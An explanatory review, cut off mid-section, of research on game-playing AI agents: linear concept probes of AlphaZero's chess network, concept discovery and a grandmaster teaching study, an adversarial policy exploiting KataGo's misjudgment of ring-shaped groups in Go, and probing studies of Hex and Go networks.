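# Concept Probes and Adversarial Attacks on Superhuman Game Agents

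## Self-play game agents, concept probes and adversarial opponents

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing only against itself, and it plays all three better than any human. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) could nevertheless predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its neural network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a Go program that loses to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program of the time and a close relative of AlphaZero. The program won by leading KataGo to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. The two findings do not contradict each other, because they concern different games and different programs, but they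 raise the question of whether a program that plays at a superhuman level and has recognisable concepts also has an understanding that holds up in every position.

### How an AlphaZero-style agent works

A self-play agent is a program that improves by playing against itself. AlphaZero and similar programs combine a neural network that evaluates a single position with a search that uses the network to look ahead.

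The network receives a position as a stack of grids of numbers. In AlphaZero's chess version, the stack has 119 8-by-8 grids, which encode the current position, the seven before it, and extras such as castling rights. Twenty layers transform these numbers in sequence, and each layer outputs 16,384 numbers. Each layer after the first computes a correction from the previous layer's output and adds it to that output. Researchers look for concepts in these intermediate numbers, called the network's activations.

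After the last layer, the network splits into two "heads". The policy head outputs p, the probability of each possible move, and the value head outputs v, the expected result of the game. The whole network computes (p, v) = f(z), where z is the position.

The search, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the position on the board, it walks down the tree, picking at each step the move a with the highest score

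Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the policy head's probability for that move, N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path. Each walk counts as one visit. At the end, the agent normally plays the move with the most visits.

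The formula makes the search depend heavily on the network. Suppose a position has 100 visits and two of its moves have equal average values. The policy head rates the first move at 50%, and the search has already visited it 60 times, so its bonus is about 0.08c. The second move is rated at 0.1% and has no visits, so its bonus is 0.01c and the search chooses the first move again. With more visits, the search will eventually try the second move. But it can correct a wrong forecast only if it reaches positions where the value head's forecast is right, and those may be many moves away.

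Training starts from random numbers. The agent plays itself, with 800 search simulations per move in the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, and the games supply the training data. The value head learns to predict who won. The policy head learns to predict what the search preferred, which is usually a little better than the policy head's own first choice. For one position, training reduces the quantity

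(r − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where r is the game's result and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that move a received. The improved network then plays the next games. McGrath and colleagues ran a million such training steps and refreshed the network that played the games after every thousand. They also added random noise to the move probabilities, to keep the games varied. Still, the agent learns mostly from the kinds of position that its own play produces, and a shape that neither side has a reason to build will be rare in its experience.

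KataGo applies the same method to Go, with additions that greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Its network has extra heads, including one that predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. These heads are used only to speed up learning, not to choose moves. KataGo also receives some hand-designed information about the position, whereas AlphaZero receives little beyond the board itself.

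Leela Zero plays Go, while the similarly named Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) plays chess. Both are self-play agents in AlphaZero's style, but a result about one is not evidence about the other's game. AlphaZero has separate versions for chess, Go and shogi, and the concept study by McGrath and colleagues is about the chess version.

### Groups, capture and rings in Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. The player who controls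 more of the board at the end wins.

A group is permanently safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot fill either one first, because a stone placed there would have no liberties. A group that cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group, or capture the stones around it is dead, even while it is still on the board. Strong players rarely capture dead stones, since both sides can see how the capture would go. Much of the skill in Go is telling living groups from dead ones many moves ahead, a subject players call life and death.

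A cyclic group is a connected group that forms a closed loop around other stones. In a very small example, Black has stones on all ten points of the rim of a rectangle four points wide and three high. White has a stone on one of the two points inside, and the other is empty. The black ring has fifteen liberties, fourteen outside and one inside. If White gradually fills the fourteen outer points with safe stones, the ring has one liberty left, the empty point inside.

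If it is White's turn, White plays on the ring's last liberty and captures all ten stones. If it is Black's turn, Black can play there first and capture the single white stone. But Black's eleven stones then have only one liberty, the point where the white stone was, and White can play there and capture all eleven, so the ring is dead whoever moves first. A human beginner can work this out by counting. The rings in games against KataGo are much larger and their liberties are spread widely across the board, but the rule for capturing them is the same.

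### What "superhuman" means

A game agent is superhuman if it is stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, where both sides try to win by playing good moves. The Go agents meet this standard comfortably. ELF OpenGo, an older self-play agent, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. KataGo later beat ELF OpenGo after a modest amount of training, and subsequent KataGo networks were trained far more.

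Whether the agent is superhuman depends on how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. But they describe the same network without search as competitive with top professionals in one place, and as comparable to a top-100 European player, a good deal weaker, in another. It is safest to use "superhuman" for the network and the search together.

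A match in July 2026 gives a more recent measure of the gap. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported a heavy defeat for Shin in the first game and a win by 11.5 points in the last. The second game, which Shin won by 4.5 points, is the subject of 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report that also sets out the terms:

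| | Shin Jin-seo | KataGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head start | Two stones, worth about 17 points | None |
| Thinking time | Five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move | 20 seconds a move |
| Thinking on the opponent's time | Allowed | Not allowed |

According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers used the handicap and extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. If the head start was worth 17 points, KataGo recovered about 12 of them in the second game and about 5 in the third, even though it lost both. These figures are rough because a program that is behind may lose points by trying moves that are unlikely to work.

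Lee Sedol lost 1–4 on even terms to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in 2016. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee recalled that after retiring he lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap, and barely won a later match in which the program had a 20-second limit and he had unlimited time.

So Shin's victory is good evidence that KataGo is superhuman, but the second game, at least, is poor evidence about KataGo's worst case. In that game, Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that used up open space, then guarded the lead. This is sound play against a stronger opponent and does not depend on any particular flaw in KataGo.

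PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, had already beaten it in 2023, as The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* recounts. Pelrine used tactics learned from a program built to find KataGo's weaknesses, and thought that an intermediate amateur could learn them too, even though KataGo can give the world's best player a head start.

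### Probes and adversarial policies

An agent's results in ordinary play don't show what its network represents or how badly the agent can fail. Researchers use concept probes to study the first question and adversarial opponents to study the second.

A probe is a small model that predicts the value of a concept from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues define a concept very broadly, as any function that assigns a number to a position. Theirs include simple ones, such as a function that equals 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop and 0 otherwise. They also include graded ones, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move. For a graded concept the probe has the form

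g(z) = w · z + b,

where z now stands for the activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the same sum passes through a function that squeezes it into a probability. The researchers fit the weights on one set of positions and measure the probe's accuracy on another. If the probe does well on positions it was not fitted to, the concept is decodable.

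The probe is deliberately simple. The input already contains all the information about a chess position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the concept from the raw board, and its success would reveal little about the network. A weighted sum is much less able to do this. McGrath and colleagues also fit probes to the raw input as a comparison. When a probe does better on the activations than on the input, the network has turned information that was only implicit in the board into a form that is easy to read off, which is what the probe is designed to detect.

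An adversarial policy is a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim, using legal moves. It cannot tamper with the board or the victim's network. The adversary of Wang and colleagues could place stones or pass, like any Go player. Its only special access was the ability to run the victim's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of KataGo can.

The tool is designed to detect weaknesses, even ones that rarely come up in normal games. In game theory, the measure of a player's weakness is called exploitability. Let u(A, V) be the average result that player A gets against victim V, and let u* be the result that A would get if both sides played perfectly. The exploitability of V is the largest value of u(A, V) − u* over all players A. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible states. But any adversary that does better than u* gives a lower bound,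 and one that wins nearly every game shows that the exploitability is large.

An adversary could beat KataGo simply by being better at Go. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Since the adversary loses to amateurs, it must be beating KataGo by exploiting something specific to it, not through general skill.

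It was not obvious in advance that such an adversary would exist, because self-play already trains each version of the agent against an opponent that takes advantage of its mistakes. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proof does not cover a finite training run with an imperfect network. In practice, self-play does seem to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find.

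A concept probe can miss failures in rare positions because its accuracy is an average over a sample of positions. If a shape appears in one position in 10,000, a test set of 30,000 positions, the size that McGrath and colleagues used for graded concepts, would contain about three examples. Even if the network's information were wrong in all three, the probe's score would barely change. An adversary can show that a failure exists, but a lost game does not reveal which computation went wrong. If a search for adversaries finds nothing, a weakness may still exist but be hard to find.

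### Decodable, used and correct

People easily go from saying that a network contains a concept to saying that it understands the concept. That step can involve at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations on held-out positions. This shows only correlation, and McGrath and colleagues state that their method cannot establish causation "in any forms". A network might carry information about the bishop pair as a by-product of some other calculation, even if neither head uses it.

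A stronger claim is that the network causally uses the concept, meaning that changing this information inside the network changes the move or the evaluation in the expected way. Testing this requires an intervention. For example, researchers might alter the activations to indicate that one side has a bishop pair when it does not, then check whether the value head's forecast improves for that side. If it does not, the probe may have found information that the network encodes but does not use.

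The most demanding claim is that the agent judges the concept correctly in all kinds of positions, including rare ones and ones an opponent has set up to cause errors. If the agent also acts on that judgment, this can be called robust understanding. Causal use of the concept does not guarantee such understanding. For example, a Go network might estimate whether a group is safe by a shortcut that works for almost every shape in normal games. A probe for safety would score well, and intervening on the same information would change the network's moves. But the network would still misjudge any shape for which the shortcut fails, and would choose moves based on that error.

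The demanding claim also does not imply the weakest one. A network could judge a concept perfectly but store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract, so a failed probe does not prove that the network lacks the concept. The demanding claim is hard to support because it covers every position, while probes and interventions sample only some of them, and a single well-documented failure is enough to refute it.

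## Chess concepts decoded from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues released their study of AlphaZero as a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in PNAS in 2022. One of them, Vladimir Kramnik, was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. AlphaZero allowed an unusually clean test of whether a neural network can develop human concepts without human help. Earlier researchers had found such concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks learn from pictures and text that people produced, so the concepts may come from the data. AlphaZero was trained without human games, and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing or evaluating positions as people do.

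### Concepts and positions

Probing for a concept requires a program that computes its value in any position, and chess engines already contain many of these. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a strong conventional engine. Its evaluation function adds up scores that its programmers defined by hand for features such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety and threats. The total is also one of the concepts in the study. The team chose this older version because a book on AlphaZero's style had already compared the two programs in detail.

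The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves. Some are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pinned piece (one that cannot move without exposing its king to attack). Others are counts, such as the number of pawns with no friendly pawn on an adjacent file.

The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase, a large archive of human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions for fitting the probes on graded concepts, 30,000 for tuning them and 30,000 for testing them. For yes-no concepts, they balanced the sets so that half the positions were positive examples, which left 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. They used the same positions for every version of the network, so any rise in a probe's score during training must come from a change in the network.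 However, the study covers only the kinds of position that people reach when they play each other.

### One probe, step by step

The probe g(z) is the weighted sum w · z + b over one layer's 16,384 activations z, passed through σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) if the concept is yes-no. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where cₙ is the true value of the concept in training position n and N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could partly memorise its training positions. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers picked it for each probe from two or three candidate values, using the tuning positions.

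A position contains a mate threat when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn.

1. A program labels each position 1 if it contains a mate threat and 0 if it does not.
2. The researchers run the positions through one saved copy of the network, for example the copy from training step 64,000, and record the activations after one layer, say the tenth. The network itself stays fixed.
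3. They fit w and b on the training positions.
4. On each test position, the probe computes a probability from the activations. Above one half, it predicts a mate threat.
5. The researchers compare these predictions with the labels and compute a score.
6. They repeat the procedure for every other layer, and for copies of the network saved at other points in training.

Each concept therefore gets a grid of scores, with layers along one axis and training steps along the other. McGrath and colleagues call this a what-when-where plot.

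The score for a yes-no concept is 2a − 1, where a is the share of correct predictions. Guessing scores 0, and a probe that is right on 90% of positions scores 0.8. For a graded concept, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − g(zₙ))² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value and the sums run over the test positions. Always predicting the average gives r² = 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. At r² = 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the standard deviation of the concept, which is a strong relationship but far from an exact one.

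To help interpret these scores, the researchers also trained probes on the raw input and fitted probes to random numbers instead of concept values. The random-number probes scored zero everywhere, but this control is rather weak, because no probe could predict fresh random numbers on positions it has not seen. It mainly checks for mistakes in the procedure. A comparison with the network at training step 0, when its weights are still random, is more informative. The untrained network already spreads the 7,616 input numbers over 16,384 activations, which could by itself make some concepts easier to decode. For many concepts, scores were low on both the input and the untrained network, so the later rise must come from what the network learned.

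### What the probes found

Stockfish's total score was surprisingly easy to decode. It combines a dozen features that programmers refined by hand, which makes it far more complex than a concept like whether a bishop is on the board. Early in AlphaZero's training, the probes could barely predict the score. Their predictions began to improve after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onward r² was above 0.75 once a position had passed through ten layers.

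Scores for many other concepts also stayed low until around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training, and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers, or half the network, and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished most of the computation relevant to these concepts by that point, and that the later layers either select moves or compute features outside the list of concepts. They also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using any labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

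Scores for check and for the capture of a queen rose gradually over the early layers, partly because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. The network therefore needs several layers to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the opposite corner. In the first layer, for example, one pattern marked possible diagonal moves, but only those of up to three squares.

Mate threats behaved differently, with scores that kept rising through the whole network. Detecting one means working out what the opponent could do next, including whether the king would have any escape. This suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before any search begins. (Other researchers have since looked for longer look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero.)

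In well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance were easiest to decode at an early layer and much harder to decode later on. (Imbalance is a bonus for favourable mixes of pieces, such as two bishops instead of a bishop and a knight.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in an intermediate step and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. The probes alone can't distinguish between these explanations. For material, it is also plausible that AlphaZero may value pieces differently from Stockfish. After 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to decode from the later layers, while AlphaZero was still getting stronger. A plain difference in piece values, without Stockfish's adjustments, showed no such decline and became easier to decode with depth.

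A few concepts never became decodable, and most of these involved pawns. One was the number of a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its only bishop. AlphaZero may not represent this number, or the penalty on the probe's weights may have prevented the probe from decoding it. A side can have up to eight pawns spread over many squares, so a probe would need to draw on many activations to count them, which the penalty discourages.

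The researchers also asked how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. They fitted the formula

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b),

which predicts the value head's output from a list of concept values c, without using the activations at all. With piece counts as the only concepts, the weights settled after 128,000 steps close to the values that beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight and nine for a queen. With broader concepts, material became important early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance ended up with a weight near zero. That fits the probe results, since imbalance was no longer decodable at the last layer before the heads.

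Kramnik came to similar conclusions by watching games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, before seeing the other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely. The version from 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 games. In his view, the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The later version won 79 games of that match, drew 20 and lost one. This is one expert's opinion, but it is based on how the program played and not on its activations, so it is fairly independent support for the order in which the concepts appeared.

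A second training run from a different random start gave very similar probe results, but move probabilities were less consistent between runs. Across four training runs, the policy head gave the Berlin Defence, one of Black's two main replies to the Ruy Lopez opening, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. Many players now consider the two replies equally good, so none of these networks is necessarily wrong. But it seems that we could not predict a particular network's move from a list of its decodable concepts.

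### Positions with the largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the errors of a good probe, the one for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They picked out the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

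The likely reason is that the two programs search differently. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and White is about to recapture. An evaluation that counts the pieces on the board will rate White's position as terrible, because White is temporarily a queen down. Stockfish can use such an evaluation because its search automatically continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The probe seems to have detected this in the activations.

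The researchers found this pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, and they did not tune the cutoff, so it is probably not the result of searching through many cases. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they never altered the network to test it. Even so, the example is a reminder that the scores measure agreement with Stockfish 8, not the truth about the position. In these 12 positions, the probe's "errors" may reflect AlphaZero evaluating the position better than Stockfish 8 did. Similarly, if both programs misjudged a position in the same way, the probe would be scored as correct.

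### What a high score leaves open

The fit between concepts and the value head is only a correlation, like the probe results. Material may predict AlphaZero's evaluation because the network computes material, or because it computes something else that is usually correlated with it.

A probe can be confounded, meaning that it detects something that tends to occur with the concept rather than the concept itself. A probe for mate threats, for instance, might really detect that several enemy pieces are close to the king. Because the two often occur together, the probe would do well on held-out positions from ordinary games, but it could fail badly in positions where they don't. Held-out testing therefore can't show that the network represents the concept.

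No particular probe score establishes that the network represents a concept. McGrath and colleagues find a sharp rise in the score during training more convincing than any fixed level, because it shows that the network is making the information easier to extract. Low scores are also hard to interpret. The probes for Stockfish's overall threat score did relatively poorly, although those for specific threats, such as mate or the capture of a queen, did well. AlphaZero may detect the same threats as Stockfish but weight them differently.

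The penalty on weights can lower a probe's score even when the network has all the information. Suppose one activation per square signals that the opponent's queen can be captured there. A penalised probe may keep only the weights for squares where this happens often, and it will then miss captures on the rarer squares.

Showing that AlphaZero causally uses a concept would require an intervention, which the researchers explain is difficult in chess. For example, a queen may be shielding its king from an enemy rook that could capture the queen. One could test how the threat to the queen affects AlphaZero by moving only the queen to safety, but this would leave the king in check and change many other concepts. The alternative is to edit the activations that the probe relies on and leave the board unchanged. This tests more directly whether the network uses the information, but the edit could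 produce a combination of activations that no real position would produce, causing later layers to give meaningless output.

The study also covers only the network, without search, so the policy head's favourite move is not necessarily the move that AlphaZero would play.

### Extracting concepts that human players lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero has concepts that people don't. Five of the six authors had also worked on the probing study. The team could not reuse that study's method, because nobody can write a program to label positions for a concept that nobody knows. They started from AlphaZero's search instead.

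For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference, and that it is more strongly present along the preferred line. They therefore look for a sparse list of weights v such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t,

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations t moves into the preferred and the inferior line. If the purpose of the plan is to prevent something, the inequality points the other way. To avoid explaining arbitrary choices, the researchers used only pairs of lines between which the search had a clear preference.

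The researchers looked for these concepts in positions that were likely to be difficult. From 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself, they kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and a slightly weaker, earlier version preferred different moves. They also focused on two late layers, where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that grandmaster games lacked. At layer 19, the activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from grandmaster games. The raw inputs did not show this gap. It is only a loose sign of additional knowledge, since a new direction need not correspond to anything useful.

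Most of the candidate concepts were of little interest, because they were already familiar or fitted only a single position. Two filters removed these:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For a useful concept, it should improve more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
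- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each v from the main directions in the activations for human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. The novelty test compares sets of games, not what people know, so a strong player might already know a surviving concept but rarely get to use it.

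The same study contains a limited test of causal use, which the earlier one lacked. Schut and colleagues extracted concept vectors for 14 known strategic themes, such as open files and outposts for knights, from a standard set of puzzles. They then replaced the activations z with

(1 − α) z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v,

which mixes in a small amount of the concept vector, with α and β controlling how much. After this change, the policy head could solve more of the puzzles on the corresponding theme. The gains were larger for vectors that had done better on held-out data, which makes it less likely that any small disturbance would have had the same effect. So AlphaZero's policy head does appear to use some strategic information of this kind.

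In a tuning run on two of the themes, the puzzle score for a layer in the policy head fell from 59.4 at the best value of β, which sets the size of the change, to 40.3 at the highest. The score may have fallen because large edits push the network into states that it never reaches in play, as McGrath and colleagues had warned. The experiment used known themes and the policy head without search, so it is not evidence that AlphaZero uses the newly extracted concepts in the same way.

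### Teaching four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the new concepts, the researchers recruited Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the strongest players in the world. Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, which differed between players. They saw only chess positions, without names or descriptions of the concepts.

The grandmasters first spent two hours solving four puzzles per concept. They then spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reason.

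Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, report the scores without saying which player achieved which:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
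| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. But with those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts is at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Pure chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

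One of the successful concepts shows what the players were learning. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra bishop move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly weaker. In one line, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

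In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster called the pawn push "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The player may have learned a specific concept or a more general lesson, such as taking strange-looking preparatory moves seriously.

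The researchers raise this second possibility, although they think players this strong already look for unusual ideas. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty. A comparison group would have helped with both problems. When they taught concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero, they compared the results with training on random positions, but the human study had no comparable group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero lines. Schut and colleagues describe the human study as a proof of concept, which seems right. The study suggests that AlphaZero's moves contain ideas that top players can pick up, but it doesn't establish that the players learned the particular concepts the method extracted.

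The study also recorded a disagreement over the best move in a position where AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also held the draw without risk and gave the opponent chances to make mistakes. AlphaZero trains against an opponent as strong as itself, so its training does little to make it favor one drawn line over another.

### Positions that neither study tested

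To avoid teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's mistakes, Schut and colleagues tried to choose positions that AlphaZero understands. They had AlphaZero play against itself from each candidate position and kept the position only if the results agreed with the value head's forecast. They also dropped positions in which the forecast changed between win, draw and loss along the lines they planned to show. These rules are sensible for teaching, but they remove many of the positions in which AlphaZero's judgment is unreliable, which matter most for robust understanding. The first check could also miss some errors. AlphaZero plays both sides, so if it misjudges a position in the same way as White and as Black, the games could confirm the wrong forecast.

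McGrath and colleagues applied no such filter, but their positions come from games between people who weren't trying to create positions that AlphaZero would misjudge. Neither team trained an opponent to find such positions or checked whether its probes or concept vectors still worked in games that AlphaZero was losing. Schut and colleagues do mention earlier evidence that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial changes, and give it as a reason to study its representations more closely.

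A direct test would apply the existing probes to positions in which an adversary is beating AlphaZero. If a probe for king safety were still accurate when AlphaZero allowed checkmate, the network would contain the information but not use it. If the probe failed too, the network might have evaluated the danger incorrectly, or the probe might have been relying on a feature that matches king safety only in normal games. Outside researchers cannot run this test on AlphaZero itself, because training an adversary like the one that beat KataGo requires a copy of the victim network, and DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's.

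## Concept studies in Hex and Go networks

Anyone can download an open-source agent's network, record its activations and build test positions. Researchers have done this with a Hex agent and several Go networks. One team ran probes and playing tests on the same agent, and another researcher edited a network's activations to see whether this changed its move.

### A Hex agent and its concepts

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. Pieces stay in place for the whole game, and one player always wins.

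In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a Hex agent that Andy Jones had trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9-by-9 board. It is small, with eight layers of 512 neurons and a search of 64 visits per move. Playing first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional program. The first player can always win with perfect play, so the agent made a losing mistake in each of the 8% it lost.

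The simplest concept in the study is the bridge. Two pieces of the same colour form a bridge if they do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. The opponent can't separate them, because if the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can connect the pieces by filling the other.

Lovering and colleagues took nine such patterns from guides for human players. Seven help players make or block connections. The other two mark cells not worth filling: dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which in effect already belong to one player.

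### Probing and playing the same concept

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. They placed the concept's pattern at different points, added random enemy pieces, and made comparison boards by scattering the pattern's pieces. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds of board apart.

Their control is stricter than the random numbers McGrath and colleagues used. They shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the shapes, and trained new probes on the shuffled boards. A probe that can work out the pattern by itself should do well on these too. The score, called selectivity, is accuracy on real boards minus accuracy on shuffled ones.

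The behavioural tests put the agent in positions where it has to use the concept to win. A test for the bridge works like this:

1. The researchers place a black bridge and connect its two pieces to the top and bottom edges, so that the bridge is the only gap in Black's chain.
2. They give White a chain that will win if Black fails to close the gap.
3. White fills one of the bridge's two empty cells.
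4. The agent, playing Black, passes if it fills the other cell and wins.

Each concept had 100 test boards. For dead and captured cells, no single move is correct, so the agent played against itself from the test position and passed the test if it never filled the dead or captured cell.

The tests need a forced win because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. On one board where the agent could have won immediately, its search usually chose a slower winning move. A looser test would have counted this as a failure to understand the concept.

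By the end of training, the agent could use all seven useful patterns to win, and probes decoded five of them with high selectivity. The probes detected the other two, which were near the edge of the board, almost as easily on shuffled boards as on real ones, so the playing tests were more informative for those two patterns.

Dead and captured cells had lower probe scores, and the agent filled such cells in 25% of the tests. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, cite this as a case where an agent encodes a concept without applying it. That reading may be too strong, because the 25% figure doesn't separate real mistakes from harmless moves. Filling a dead cell wastes a move, but this doesn't affect the result once the game is decided, and the agent often wastes moves in won positions.

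### Search found the moves first

Lovering and colleagues repeated the behavioural tests and the probes on about 20 copies of the agent saved during training. They dated the start of learning to the first copy that scored 5% above the initial level. Performance in the behavioural tests began to improve about halfway through training, probe accuracy began to improve later, and both levelled off near the end. The agent with search also started passing the behavioural tests before the policy head did on its own.

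The researchers conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network then absorbs them. This fits the way AlphaZero trains, since the policy head learns to imitate the search. The order in which Jones's agent learned also supports the conclusion. Its network receives the board as a flat list that does not indicate which cells are neighbours. The researchers could recover the neighbours almost perfectly from the first layer's weights by the 15th of 20 copies, but the network began to learn them only after the agent had started to do better in the behavioural tests. It therefore seems unlikely that the early successes came from a network that recognised shapes.

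But passing these tests may be weak evidence that an agent has discovered a concept. In the bridge test, the correct reply completes Black's chain and ends the game, so a search can find it by trying it, without representing bridges. Lovering and colleagues also point out that all of their tests for the useful patterns fit one simple idea, stopping an opponent who is about to complete a chain. The exact order is also uncertain, because a 5% rise in pass rate and a 5% rise in probe accuracy are not equivalent amounts of learning.

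The study did not test whether the probed concepts causally affect the agent's play. The researchers did not alter the activations or check whether the agent misplayed the boards on which a probe failed. They scattered pieces at random, so their boards include unusual positions, but this is a much weaker test than an opponent looking for mistakes.

### Go vocabulary in two networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, labeled Go positions using comments from an archive of games reviewed by volunteer teachers. They kept 9,524 games on the full-size board, with 458,182 comments. A position counted as an example of "atari" if the comment on it contained that word. They did this for 30 common Go terms and, for comparison, 60 ordinary words. They also wrote programs to label four patterns directly from the board: eyes, walls, cuts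 (moves that keep two enemy groups apart) and ladders (a kind of capturing race).

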